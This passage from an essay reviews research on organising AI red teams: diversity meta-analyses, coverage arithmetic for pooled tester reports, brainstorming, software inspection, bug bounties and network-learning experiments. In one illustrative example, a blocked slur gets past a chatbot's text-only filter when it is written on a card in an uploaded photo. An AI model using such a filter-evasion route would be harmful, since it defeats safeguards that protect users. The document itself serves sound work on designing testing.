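| Demographic | Gender, age, ethnicity, nationality | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 | −0.18 to 0.21 |
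| Cognitive | Education, values, personality | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 | −0.17 to 0.21 |
| Job-related | Function, length of service | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 | −0.15 to 0.23 |

All three averages are positive but very small. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.014 means that about 50.4% of teams with above-average demographic diversity also perform above average. The true figure may be lower, because Wallrich and colleagues estimated that significant negative results for demographic diversity were published only about a third as often as they should have been, although this estimate was very uncertain.

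Gender and nationality diversity had small positive correlations with performance, while age and ethnic diversity had no significant ones. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that people of different nationalities bring different knowledge, which fits the example of the Singaporean tester. But ethnicity accounted for only 9% of the demographic results, and top management teams made up 43% of the whole dataset. Few of these teams did work similar to searching for hidden faults.

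The average correlation across all kinds of diversity was 0.056 for creativity and innovation, compared with 0.020 for other outcomes. This difference came from cognitive and job-related diversity, not demographic diversity. Wallrich and colleagues summarise earlier meta-analyses that conflict on whether demographic diversity is associated with more creativity and innovation. Stahl and colleagues (2010) found a correlation of 0.16 between cultural diversity and creativity, while Bell and colleagues (2011) found that gender and ethnic diversity were associated with slightly worse performance, particularly on innovation.

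A tiny average correlation between diversity and performance doesn't rule out an interaction with inclusion. If the correlation were 0.1 in well-integrated teams and −0.1 in divided ones, with equal numbers of each, the average would be zero. Wallrich and colleagues planned to test for this using two measures of inclusion, diversity climate (how much an organisation values differences) and psychological safety (the sense that one can speak up without being punished or embarrassed). They abandoned both tests because very few studies reported either measure, and those that did always reported good conditions. Some individual studies they cite found that psychological safety strengthened the link between diversity and performance, and at least one had mixed results.

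The studies did test two conditions related to integration. Diversity was no more useful in teams whose members depended heavily on each other's work, and how long a team had worked together made no consistent difference. Neither condition is a good measure of inclusion, because colleagues can work closely together for years without listening to each other.

Diversity had a slightly more positive link with performance in countries with low power distance, where people are less accepting of hierarchy. Wallrich and colleagues think sharing authority makes room for different perspectives. National culture is a very indirect measure of what happens inside a team, and it explained less than 1% of the variation between results.

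Closer contact might even remove a useful barrier. Wallrich and colleagues cite the suggestion that some barriers to communication improve a discussion because people have to state assumptions they would otherwise leave unsaid. For example, an engineer who has to explain to an outsider why a refund button is safe may notice that the button is unsafe.

### How large could the interaction be?

The 9% in Homan and colleagues' experiment probably overstates the effect in working teams, and it concerns beliefs and divided information. In the video-game study, bonding and its interaction with gender diversity together explained about 0.4% of the variation in originality. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an effect seen in a carefully arranged laboratory task may be hard to detect in real teams.

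Wallrich and colleagues' results allow another rough estimate of how much inclusion matters. About nine in ten of the true correlations between demographic diversity and performance are below 0.21. If differences in inclusion caused all of the variation between studies, the correlation would be about 0.21 or higher in the most inclusive tenth of studies. At a correlation of 0.21, about 57% of teams with above-average diversity would perform above average, compared with 50.4% overall. Inclusion should explain only part of the variation, because tasks, countries and measures of performance also differ between studies. But one study can contain both inclusive and divided teams, and a single correlation for all of them would hide a larger interaction between diversity and inclusion.

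The direct tests also cover a narrow range of differences. Homan and colleagues, Nishii, and Vedres and Vásárhelyi all studied groups divided by gender. Nationality is a better guide than gender to whether a tester knows a particular slur, but the support for nationality comes from a single study of psychological safety that Wallrich and colleagues cite, not from a pooled estimate.

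## Can diverse testers who never talk find more failures?

People who test a chatbot can work separately and have an organiser merge their reports, whereas many of the teams in those studies had to produce one thing together. A short calculation shows that a diverse team working this way can find more failures than a uniform one if the members' backgrounds affect which failures they find. In experiments on similar searches, separate work mostly did better, at least at the start, but few of these experiments varied who was searching.

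### The arithmetic of pooled reports

Let p_ij be the probability that tester i finds failure j. The tester misses it with probability 1 − p_ij. If the testers' successes are independent, the probability that everyone misses it is the product of these numbers. The failure reaches the merged list unless everyone misses it, so for the whole team:

Expected finds = Σ_j [1 − Π_i (1 − p_ij)]

Π is the product over testers, and Σ is the sum over failures. Dividing the sum by the total number of failures gives the expected coverage. The formula has no term for communication.

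Suppose a chatbot has 50 failures of type A, which involve Singlish, and 50 of type B, which involve Nigerian Pidgin. A tester from Singapore finds each type A failure with probability 0.3 and each type B failure with probability 0.05, and a tester from Nigeria has the reverse probabilities. These numbers are invented. Four testers from Singapore all miss a given type A failure with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so on average they find 76% of the 50, which is 38. The last row of the table describes testers who find each failure of either type with probability 0.175.

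| Team of four | Type A found | Type B found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Singaporeans | 38.0 | 9.3 | 47.3 |
| Two Singaporeans, two Nigerians | 27.9 | 27.9 | 55.8 |
| Any four testers with 0.175 for both types | 26.8 | 26.8 | 53.7 |

Each of these testers would find 17.5 failures alone, so every team makes 70 finds before the organiser removes duplicates. The final totals differ only because the testers' finds overlap more on some teams than on others. The organiser removes about 23 duplicates from the four Singaporeans' finds and 14 from the mixed team's.

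In the last row, any four testers find 53.7 failures, so diversity adds nothing. A diverse team whose members never talk will find more failures only if demographic identity changes which failures a person tends to find. For example, two women and two men from Singapore who all know the same slang will find 47.3 failures, like any other Singaporean team. Whether identity does change what AI testers find is an empirical question that can't be settled by this arithmetic.

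When identity does matter, mixing the team raises the number of failures found by 8.5, even though the testers never talk. The effect of diversity among isolated testers, b1, is therefore above zero, so the claim that diversity helps only in integrated teams is false for this chatbot.

Whatever the numbers, an evenly mixed team finds at least as many failures as the two uniform teams find on average. This is because its chance of missing a failure is the geometric mean of the uniform teams' chances, and a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average. For a Singlish failure, the uniform teams miss with probabilities 0.24 and 0.81, which average 0.53, while the mixed team misses with probability 0.44.

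A mixed team can still find fewer failures than the better of the two single-nationality teams. If each Singaporean had a 0.3 probability of finding any given one of 100 failures, and each Nigerian had a 0.05 probability, four Singaporeans would find 76 on average, while two Singaporeans and two Nigerians would find only 55.8. The mixed team would lose far more failures by replacing strong testers with weaker ones than it would gain from reduced overlap.

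The case for adding a different kind of tester is stronger when others have already searched, which is true when the goal is to find novel failures. After four Singaporeans have finished, a fifth Singaporean would find 5.6 new failures on average, and a Nigerian would find 12.8.

Independence is the weakest assumption here. If all the testers have read about the same trick on the same forum, their findings will overlap more than the formula predicts, wherever they come from. Talking could also change each tester's chance of finding a failure, since a hint from a colleague may help them find one they would have missed.

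### A theorem about diverse problem solvers

A better-known mathematical argument is Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, each problem solver has a method for improving on a candidate solution and sometimes gets stuck. Group members work in relay, each starting where the last one got stuck. Hong and Page assume that no solver always reaches the best solution alone, but that someone in the pool can improve on any worse solution. Given a large enough pool, a group drawn at random then does better than a group of the individually best solvers, because the best solvers in a very large pool all use the same method and get stuck in the same places.

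The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is trivial, because its conclusion is practically built into its assumptions, and that it has no bearing on real teams. Even without that objection, the theorem would only weakly support recruiting by gender or ethnicity, because it models diversity of methods, which Hong and Page themselves distinguish from diversity of identity. The solvers also have to pass their work to each other, so the theorem doesn't describe testers who never communicate.

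### Adding up results or agreeing on one answer

The coverage formula applies only where one person's success is enough. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how members' contributions combine into a group result. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) uses two of his categories. In an additive task, such as clearing snow, the result is the sum or average of members' contributions. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a riddle, the result depends only on the best contribution.

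A group that needs one joint answer has to recognise and accept the best contribution, and a divided team can fail to do that even when one member is right. Much of the evidence on diversity and performance comes from company boards and management teams, which face this problem constantly. A safety panel also faces it whenever it has to return a single verdict.

Searching for failures is much closer to an additive task, because separate reports add up once the organiser removes duplicates. The exceptions are failures that two people can find only by combining their knowledge, such as the shop chatbot's unconfirmed refunds.

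Diehl and Stroebe place brainstorming between the two categories, because participants are told to produce as many ideas as possible but the purpose is to get some good ones. Red teaming also combines these goals. A lab may care more about one way to extract instructions for a weapon than about 50 ways to get a rude joke. More attempts make a serious finding more likely, but someone must then recognize it.

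### People think of more ideas alone

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958 by comparing groups of four that talked for 12 minutes with nominal groups, in which four people worked alone and the researchers pooled their ideas. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas. Diehl and Stroebe list 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the other four experiments, which all used pairs, found no difference.

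In their first experiment, Diehl and Stroebe asked 48 boys at a German secondary school how to improve relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. In 15 minutes, groups of four that talked produced an average of 32 different ideas if they expected the researchers to assess each member, and 24 if they expected an assessment of the whole group. Nominal groups, whose members worked alone, produced 84 and 65 respectively. The average idea was about equally original in every condition, but the nominal groups had more ideas that counted as good: 13 and 6, compared with 3 and 2 for the groups that talked.

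The first of three possible explanations is that people in groups put in less effort because they expect others to do the work. The experiment supports this slightly, since people produced more when they expected to be assessed individually, but the difference between working alone and talking in a group was much larger.

People may also keep ideas to themselves because they fear what others will think. In another experiment, students working alone produced about 33 ideas on the guest-worker question when nobody was watching, and about 15 when they believed other students would later watch a video of them. But when Diehl and Stroebe compared talking and nominal groups under different levels of this pressure, the pressure didn't explain most of the gap between the two kinds of group.

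The remaining explanation is production blocking. Only one person can speak at a time, so the others have to wait. Diehl and Stroebe tested this by putting students in separate rooms and asking them to suggest ways of reducing unemployment. A panel of lights showed when someone else was speaking. Some students had to stay silent until all the lights were off, and others could ignore the lights.

| Setting | Had to wait to speak | Heard the others | Ideas per group of four |
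|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one room | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore lights | No | No | 102.7 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | No | No | 106.0 |

Having to wait roughly halved the number of ideas, whether or not the students could hear each other. There were only three groups in each condition, but the gap is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. The students didn't run out of time either, because the groups that met in one room talked for only 73% of the session. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed that the delay between having an idea and saying it disrupts the thinking that produces more ideas, and tested this in three experiments with individuals at computer terminals.

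Mullen, Johnson and Salas found the same loss in a 1991 meta-analysis of the experiments. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, a review of three decades of work, identifies production blocking as a major cause.

The table lacks the condition of most interest for red teaming, in which people can hear each other without also having to wait. Testers with a shared message channel work this way, typing prompts to the model while colleagues post their findings. So did the French students who suggested uses for a box, but Peter and colleagues had no nominal groups to compare them with. The brainstorming results are therefore a good reason not to make testers take turns in a meeting, but a much weaker reason to forbid a message channel.

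The experiments also provide no evidence about diversity. All the participants in Diehl and Stroebe's first two experiments were male, and in the other two each group was all men or all women. In the equation for the claim, their results concern b2, the effect of letting a uniform team talk, which was strongly negative. Estimating b1 or b3 would require comparing diverse teams with uniform ones.

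### Working alone first

Organisers can have testers work alone first and then together. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, asked 44 students at the University of Pennsylvania to invent products for other students. In one condition, groups of four worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, called the hybrid, students worked alone for ten minutes and then together for twenty. Every student did both, with a different type of product each time, so differences in talent between groups could not explain any difference in results between the two conditions.

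The hybrid produced about three times as many ideas. On average, they also scored 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale of business value, as judged by a panel of MBA students, and 0.35 points higher on a scale of how likely potential customers were to buy the product. The hybrid's advantage was larger for each group's five best ideas than for the average idea. Ideas that built on the previous one were no better than others, which contradicts a common argument for group brainstorming.

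The groups were poor at recognising their best ideas. The correlation between a group's own ranking and the judges' ratings was below 0.2 in both conditions, although the hybrid groups did better. Students who ranked their own ideas before the discussion agreed with the judges more closely than either kind of group did. A red team that meets to decide which findings to submit may therefore discard some of the most valuable ones. Testers can avoid this by sending every finding to the organiser before they meet.

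The hybrid teams' advantage on the best ideas may not be very robust. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same research, in which traditional teams significantly outperformed hybrid teams on the best ideas. The 2010 article supersedes that version, but the reversal suggests that the result depends on how quality is measured or analysed. Girotra and colleagues also had no purely nominal groups, so they can't show whether the twenty minutes of talk added anything. Like Diehl and Stroebe, they compared ways of working rather than teams with different members.

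### Faults in software documents

Software inspection is a closer comparison than product invention, because finding a hidden fault is harder to do well than inventing a product. In a traditional inspection, each reviewer reads a document alone, and then the team meets to go through it. Lawrence Votta of AT&T examined 20 design inspections and reported in 1993 that only about 5% of the faults were first found at the meeting. A later study of more than 100 code inspections at AT&T put the figure at 33%, though it ranged from 0% to 80% across meetings.

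McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, tried to explain the difference. They learned from interviews that some developers searched for faults before the meeting, while others only familiarised themselves with the code and searched later. Reviewers who wait will seem to find a lot at meetings, even if the discussion contributes nothing. In the notes that covered how faults came up at meetings, only 30% of the faults first found there had emerged during or right after a visible discussion. People may have found many of the others just by looking at the code again.

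A fair test has to give people who don't meet the same second chance to find faults as people who do. McCarthy and colleagues assigned 21 graduate students to seven teams of three and gave them two specifications to inspect, one for a system that monitors water levels (42 known faults) and one for a car's cruise control (26 known faults). Each inspection had two phases of equal maximum length. The table shows the average share of the known faults that teams found.

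| First phase | Second phase | Water levels | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | Search alone again | 47% | 42% |
| Search alone | Meeting | 29% | 23% |
| Read alone without recording faults | Search at a meeting | 38% | 15% |

Teams that never met did best on both documents. Overall, they found 46% of the faults, roughly twice the share found by teams that met. The overall comparison exaggerates their advantage, because teams generally did better on the water-level document, which was used in four of the five inspections without a meeting and two of the eight with a meeting. Some of the percentages in the table also come from a single team. McCarthy and colleagues treated the experiment as a first run and drew no definite conclusions from it.

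They also looked for faults that meetings might be especially good at revealing. Nine faults in the water-level document and three in the other were more likely to be found in inspections with meetings. With so few teams, chance could easily produce these differences, and the researchers had no independent way to identify which faults should benefit from discussion.

A larger experiment found less difference between reviewing with and without a meeting. *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) compared the two methods using 24 groups of three. Meetings took significantly more effort and did not uncover significantly more defects. However, they were significantly better at eliminating false positives (reports of faults that aren't real), and participants preferred them. Porter and Johnson (1997), in *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, reanalysed their two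 separate experiments within a common framework and found the results strikingly similar.

Eliminating false positives matters in red teaming too, as the many rejected reports in Singapore's challenge showed. This is a reason to hold a meeting to check the reports, but not to search for failures together. The annotators who check the reports don't have to be the testers.

These inspection experiments again compared separate with joint work and did not vary the reviewers' demographics. A "scenario-based" inspection method by Adam Porter and Votta, described in an article in Communications of the ACM, comes closer to testing diversity. Each reviewer looks for certain classes of error, and the method found more errors than the traditional Fagan inspection.

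The coverage formula suggests one reason why. Suppose four testers, working without assignments, would each find Singlish and Pidgin failures with probability 0.175. If two of them concentrate on Singlish, raising their probability there to 0.3 but lowering it to 0.05 for Pidgin, and the other two do the opposite, the team's total rises from 53.7 to 55.8. The organiser would have created the useful differences by assigning work, without changing who was on the team. The gain is small, though, and assigning someone to look for Singlish slurs won't help much if they don't know any.

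### How many evaluators does a website need?

Software usability researchers have measured pooling most directly. They ask evaluators to inspect an interface for problems, such as a confusing menu, and then merge the lists. In four experiments reported in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) found that individual evaluators discovered only 20% to 51% of the usability problems, but the researchers could combine several people's evaluations into one.

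Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, used data from 11 studies to model how the number of problems found grows with the number of people. Some studies used expert evaluators and others watched ordinary users. Their formula is:

Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)^i)

N is the number of problems in the interface, i is the number of people and λ is the probability that one person finds an average problem. The formula is the coverage formula with the same probability for every person and every problem. The average λ in the 11 studies was 0.31, which implies that one person finds 31% of the problems, two find 52% and five find 84%. λ ranged from 0.12 for a large suite of office programs to 0.58 for highly qualified evaluators of a telephone banking system.

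The model fitted the data very well although it has no term for communication or for differences between people. Such differences may still matter. Each curve describes people recruited for the same study, often with similar qualifications, so it doesn't show what would have happened if different kinds of people had replaced some of them.

Three groups evaluated the banking system separately. Individual evaluators without usability training found 22% of the problems on average, usability specialists found 41%, and people with expertise in both usability and that kind of interface found 60%. These figures show that experts found more problems, but not whether they found different ones. If experts find everything that novices find, adding novices to a team of experts contributes little.

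Nielsen and Landauer also proposed using the model to estimate how many problems remain, but the estimate can be too low when the testers are alike. Their method for two evaluators estimates λ as 2 − Found(2)/Found(1), and N as Found(1)/λ. In the chatbot example, one Singaporean finds 17.5 failures and two find 30.4 between them. This gives a λ of 0.26 and an N of 66, when the true number is 100. Because the two testers overlap heavily on the Singlish failures, the method underestimates how many failures remain, and the organiser may stop before most of the Pidgin failures are found.

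One Singaporean and one Nigerian tester would produce the opposite error, because the failures they find overlap so little that the estimate rises to 204. Nielsen and Landauer warn that estimates from two or three people vary widely, but adding testers of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias in the first case. A low estimate of the remaining failures is reassuring only if the testers could have found them.

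### Thousands of strangers looking for bugs

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report security flaws, and usually pay only the first person to report each one. Bug hunters therefore have a reason not to share their findings with each other, and the company pools reports from people who may never have met.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne. The number of bugs found was proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs. Individual researchers, however, soon ran out of bugs to find. With each doubling of the number of bugs a researcher had found, the frequency of further finds fell by about 72% within a single programme and 52% across all programmes.

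Maillart and colleagues see this as support for a theory that each researcher has a unique combination of skills and mindset, which uncovers a limited set of bugs. They recommend that companies put more effort into attracting new researchers than into keeping those who have already done well. If they are right, a red team organiser would also do better to replace testers regularly than to let the same group build up years of shared experience. Vedres and Vásárhelyi's advice to firms implies the opposite.

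The evidence for the theory is indirect, because Maillart and colleagues didn't measure anyone's skills, mindset or demographics. A researcher may stop finding bugs in one programme because a newer one offers easier money, and they found that existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened. The coverage formula also can't explain a more than proportional increase. If similar people search independently for a fixed set of bugs, doubling their number can at most double the finds, and usually adds less because of duplicates. The programmes with more researchers must have differed in other ways. They may have covered larger products with more bugs, or offered bigger rewards that attracted more people and made them work harder.

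*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared security reports from internal teams with those from outside bug hunters. It covered 25,358 valid reports for Chromium, the software behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 for the Firefox browser. In both browsers, the two groups differed significantly in the type of weakness they reported, the part of the browser it affected, its severity and the programming language involved. For Chromium, internal teams most often reported memory buffer errors, while outsiders most often reported code that used a pointer to memory that was no longer valid. About 79% of the outsiders' reports affected versions already released to the public, compared with 50% of the internal ones.

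Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing composition without much integration. Outsiders and employees found different things, and the company could merge their reports without having them work together. But the groups differed in whether they worked for the company, and employees have tools and access that outsiders lack. Outsiders also choose where to look with a reward in mind. A Nigerian and a Singaporean with the same tools, access and pay might report much the same weaknesses in a browser, because finding a memory error doesn't depend on the tester's dialect.

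The number of duplicate reports gives a rough idea of how much a company could gain from less overlap. Chromium had 3,905 duplicate reports and 21,453 original ones. If every duplicate had instead been a new flaw, the number of original reports would have risen by 18%. For Firefox, with 1,262 duplicates and 4,804 originals, it would have risen by 26%. A more varied set of people could add at most this much by duplicating each other less, if the total number of valid reports stayed the same. That total might also rise if some of them could find flaws that nobody else looks for.

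The overlap in an AI red team could be much larger than among browser bug hunters. Once a developer fixes a browser flaw, nobody can report it again, and developers fixed a fifth of the flaws within five days. Bug hunters also have little reason to report a flaw if they know someone else already has. In a two-week test of a chatbot that doesn't change, every tester can find the same easily triggered insult. Diversity could then reduce duplication more, but only if the differences between testers affect what they try.

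## What does communication add to a search for failures, and what does it cost?

The coverage formula only helps with failures that at least one tester could find alone. Finding a failure such as the shop chatbot's unconfirmed refunds takes knowledge that no single tester has, so testers who work separately are likely to miss it. Talking can help them combine what they know. But testers who see what works for their colleagues tend to try the same thing, so their finds overlap more.

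### A failure that takes two people

Suppose a developer has added "ceca" to a chatbot's list of blocked words. A Singaporean tester types the word, the filter blocks it, and she moves on. An engineer on the same exercise knows that the filter checks typed text but not writing inside pictures. He uploads a photograph of a man holding a card with an English insult on it and asks for a caption. The chatbot refuses, because it learned that insult in training. A card with "ceca" on it would have got through, but neither tester knows about both the word and the gap in the filter.

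No tester can find this failure alone, so a team whose members don't talk will miss it whether it has four testers or 400. In an invented example, two Singaporeans and two engineers do talk, and each of the four Singaporean-engineer pairs has an independent 0.2 chance of putting the two facts together. The probability that at least one pair succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59.

| Team of four | Chance of finding it separately | Chance of finding it by talking |
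|---|---|---|
| Four Singaporeans | 0 | 0 |
| Four engineers | 0 | 0 |
| Two of each | 0 | 0.59 |

For failures of this kind, b0, b1 and b2 in the equation for the claim are zero and only b3 is positive. Diversity therefore helps only when the team is integrated, as claimed.

Testers could also find this failure without talking to each other. A Singaporean engineer could find it alone. Or the organiser could tell every tester in advance that the filter ignores pictures, so that the Singaporean tester wouldn't need a colleague's help. That would be much easier than teaching the engineers the slurs of every dialect. But an organiser can only brief testers on facts that already seem relevant, and the fact that the filter ignores pictures may seem like a minor technical detail until someone finds the failure.

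### When everyone sees everything

An experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016), reported in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, suggests that sharing as much as possible is not the best approach for testers looking for combined failures. The participants were 144 students in Montpellier who worked in groups of six, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*

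Each student had 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virus by mixing three ingredients. Two of the 56 possible mixtures unlocked a new ingredient; one started chain A of discoveries and the other started chain B. After the third step in either chain, further progress required ingredients from both. In fully connected groups, everyone saw the other five students' remedies after every attempt. In partly connected groups, students worked in pairs and saw only their partner's remedies. From the 36th attempt, they occasionally moved between pairs.

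| Share of groups that reached the third step | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| In chain A | 50% | 91.7% |
| In chain B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| In both chains | 0% | 58.3% |

Every group that reached the third step in both chains went on to combine them. The fully connected groups had done better early on, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 attempts and then stopped improving. When somebody found a useful new ingredient, other players took it up within two attempts in almost 70% of cases, so the whole group was soon working on the same chain. Partial separation didn't always prevent this. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to choose the same chain, and in the other two, people abandoned the second chain because of a visit from another pair.

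The same thing could happen to a red team with one busy message channel. If the engineer succeeds early with pictures and posts about it, the Singaporean tester may spend her afternoon on pictures too and never look for the slurs that would have made the pictures more useful.

The experiment didn't include a group of six people with no contact, so it can't show whether some contact was better than none. In an earlier study, *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), Derex and Boyd found that groups produced more complex artefacts than individuals who worked alone for the same amount of time. A fairer comparison would be with a nominal group, meaning the same number of people working separately.

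### Same effort, more overlap

Copying could reduce discoveries because people stop experimenting once they can borrow from others. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2022), in *Experimentation in Networks*, show in a mathematical model that this can happen even when everyone plans ahead sensibly. People in the model learn from their own successes and their neighbours', and they experiment less when they expect to learn from neighbours. A denser network therefore produces less information in total, but people's welfare is highest at a middling density because discoveries are of little use to people who never hear of them.

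People can also experiment just as much and still discover less. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) describes 16 online competitions, run in pairs, among 180 people with training in statistics. Both groups in a pair got the same starting solutions and the same problem, such as choosing which of 14 variables to use in predicting a large company's weekly sales. In one group, everyone was connected to everyone else and saw the four best solutions so far. In the other, people were linked in a ring they couldn't see, and saw only the solutions of their four nearest neighbours. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could either change one variable in their own model or adopt a model they could see.

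In all eight pairs, the ring group's best solution was better than the fully connected group's. Four of the ring groups found the best possible solution, which no fully connected group did. The two kinds of group explored equally often, but 64% of people in the fully connected groups copied the best available model in the first round, so from then on most of them were making small changes to the same model. Ring groups discovered 36% more distinct solutions.

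That figure is the closest of these to a count of novel failures, but it could include poor models, whereas a count of failures would exclude prompts that don't make the chatbot misbehave. The design also encouraged herding. A leader board showed people how far behind they were, and whenever a change made someone's model worse, the software restored the previous version. A public red-teaming event with a live leader board would create some of the same pressure, particularly if the board displayed the winning prompts as well as the scores.

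Members of working red teams do copy one another. One tester told Ren and colleagues that he had used ChatGPT to rewrite a piece of misinformation in many versions, and that his whole team then adopted the method. He thought this had made the team much stronger, and it may have, but it would also have led several people to attack in the same way. Telling colleagues where one is looking should instead reduce overlap. Another tester said her team met every day to divide up the parts of the app they would attack.

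### Why the studies disagree

A simulation and a later experiment produced opposite results about which networks search best. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 problem solvers, each with a solution that had many interacting parts. If a neighbour had a better solution, a solver copied it. Otherwise, the solver changed one part of its own solution and kept the change if it helped. Networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon held the same mediocre solution.

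Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea on people in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). They ran 256 online sessions in which groups of 16 searched a map for the most rewarding spot. Well-connected groups did better than less connected ones, even though the map had many smaller peaks that were expected to trap them. Sharing information also gave higher average success than exploring independently. Everyone in these networks had the same number of neighbours, and "well connected" meant that information could cross the group in fewer steps, so the experiment compared ways of arranging contact rather than amounts of contact.

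Derex and Boyd attribute the difference from their own results to the structure of the problem. On a map, a player can jump from any point to any other, so a group on a low peak can always reach a higher one with a single lucky guess. In the remedy task, later discoveries depended on earlier ones, and a student far along chain A had to accept several bad scores in a row to start on chain B.

Whether a well-connected network helps a group depends on how its members learn from each other. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a 2016 study in which well-connected networks did better than sparser ones when members followed the most common solution, but worse when members copied individuals.

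*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) offers the explanation most relevant to diverse teams. In its simulation, 16 solvers climb a landscape with many peaks, and each has one of 100 skills, which lets it see some distant points that others can't. When solvers copy, they move to a better-placed neighbour's position, but when they collaborate, they stay where they are and learn what their neighbours' skills would reveal from there. In red teaming, copying would be pasting in a colleague's successful prompt, while collaborating would be showing the engineer a blocked word and asking what he would do with it.

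On landscapes with many peaks, a group's best solution was worse when solvers only copied each other than when the same solvers worked separately, and better when they mostly collaborated. A sparse network worked best for copying, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, while connecting everybody worked best for collaboration, as Mason and Watts had found. Weaker members' solutions lagged behind under collaboration, but groups that collaborated first and copied later got both a good best solution and a good average.

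In the model, the effect of communication depends on the group's diversity, but this follows from the model's assumptions. A neighbour with the same skill can't reveal anything new, so collaboration would add nothing to a uniform group. The simulation therefore shows what would follow if colleagues see different next steps, but it can't show that women and men, or Singaporeans and Nigerians, do. Akçakır and colleagues say it is an open empirical question when people copy and when they collaborate.

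Most of these studies also reward copying, which a count of novel failures doesn't. When a group searches for one best answer, a weak member who copies a strong one raises the group's average. A second report of a known failure adds nothing to the count, so copying has only drawbacks. Sensible testers might therefore copy less, but the habit may be hard to break. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) reports an experiment in which people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. They tended to converge on similar solutions even when an equally good alternative existed.

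Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, varied the networks of 16 people who were solving a complex problem. Dense clusters, in which a person's contacts also know each other, led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. Similarly, a close-knit group of testers might collect many odd replies from a chatbot but agree too early on what caused them.

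### Contact with breaks

An organiser can let people communicate at intervals rather than always or never. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018), participants worked in groups of three, anonymous to each other, and had 17 rounds to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Some saw their partners' latest routes after every round, some only every third round, and some never.

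| Saw partners' routes | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Average number of different routes |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Groups that took breaks from contact found the shortest route significantly more often than groups in constant contact, but not significantly more often than people who never saw each other's work. Their average route was better than that of people working separately. Even the person with the best route in a group improved most when contact followed a period apart, apparently by borrowing pieces from routes that were worse overall but different.

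The last column matters more for red teaming. Separate workers tried the most routes, about 11% more than groups with breaks, and groups in constant contact tried the fewest by a wide margin. Bernstein and colleagues say they don't expect their main result to hold for tasks in which the number of distinct contributions matters more than their quality. Searching for as many new failures as possible is close to that kind of task, while searching for the single most dangerous failure is more like finding the shortest route.

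In further trials, the software saved each person's best route for them to reload with one click. People then tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes, and breaks no longer helped, with the three kinds of group finding the shortest route in 39.1%, 39.3% and 38.1% of trials. A red team's library of successful prompts may have a similar effect, even on someone who works alone.

A rough calculation shows how many combined failures would make up for the overlap. In the earlier example, two Singaporeans and two Nigerians working separately found 55.8 of a chatbot's 100 failures. If constant contact reduced their finds in the same proportion as it reduced the number of routes, they would find about 17 fewer. Suppose the chatbot also has failures that need combined knowledge, and a team in contact finds each with probability 0.59. About 28 such failures would make up the loss. With contact every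 third round, the loss is only about 5.5, and nine or ten would be enough, provided that occasional contact works as well as constant contact for combining facts. Drawing routes is very different from attacking a chatbot, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that a few scheduled exchanges are safer than a channel that is always open, unless combined failures are common.

### The fact that only one person knows

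All of this assumes that people in contact pass on what they know, but in discussion they often don't. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the candidate the researchers had designed to be best. In other groups, the researchers divided that candidate's strengths among the members, so that each saw only some of them and tended to prefer someone else. The four members together still had all the facts, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

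Part of the explanation is simple probability, as Stasser and Titus later argued. If n people know a fact and each has a probability p of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In a panel of five with p at 0.3, a fact that everyone knows has a 0.83 chance of coming up, compared with 0.30 for a fact that only one person knows. Preferences widen this gap, because people arrive with an opinion based on what they have read and mostly discuss the facts that support it.

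Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies and found that groups mentioned far more of the information every member had than of the information only one member had. Groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all of it.

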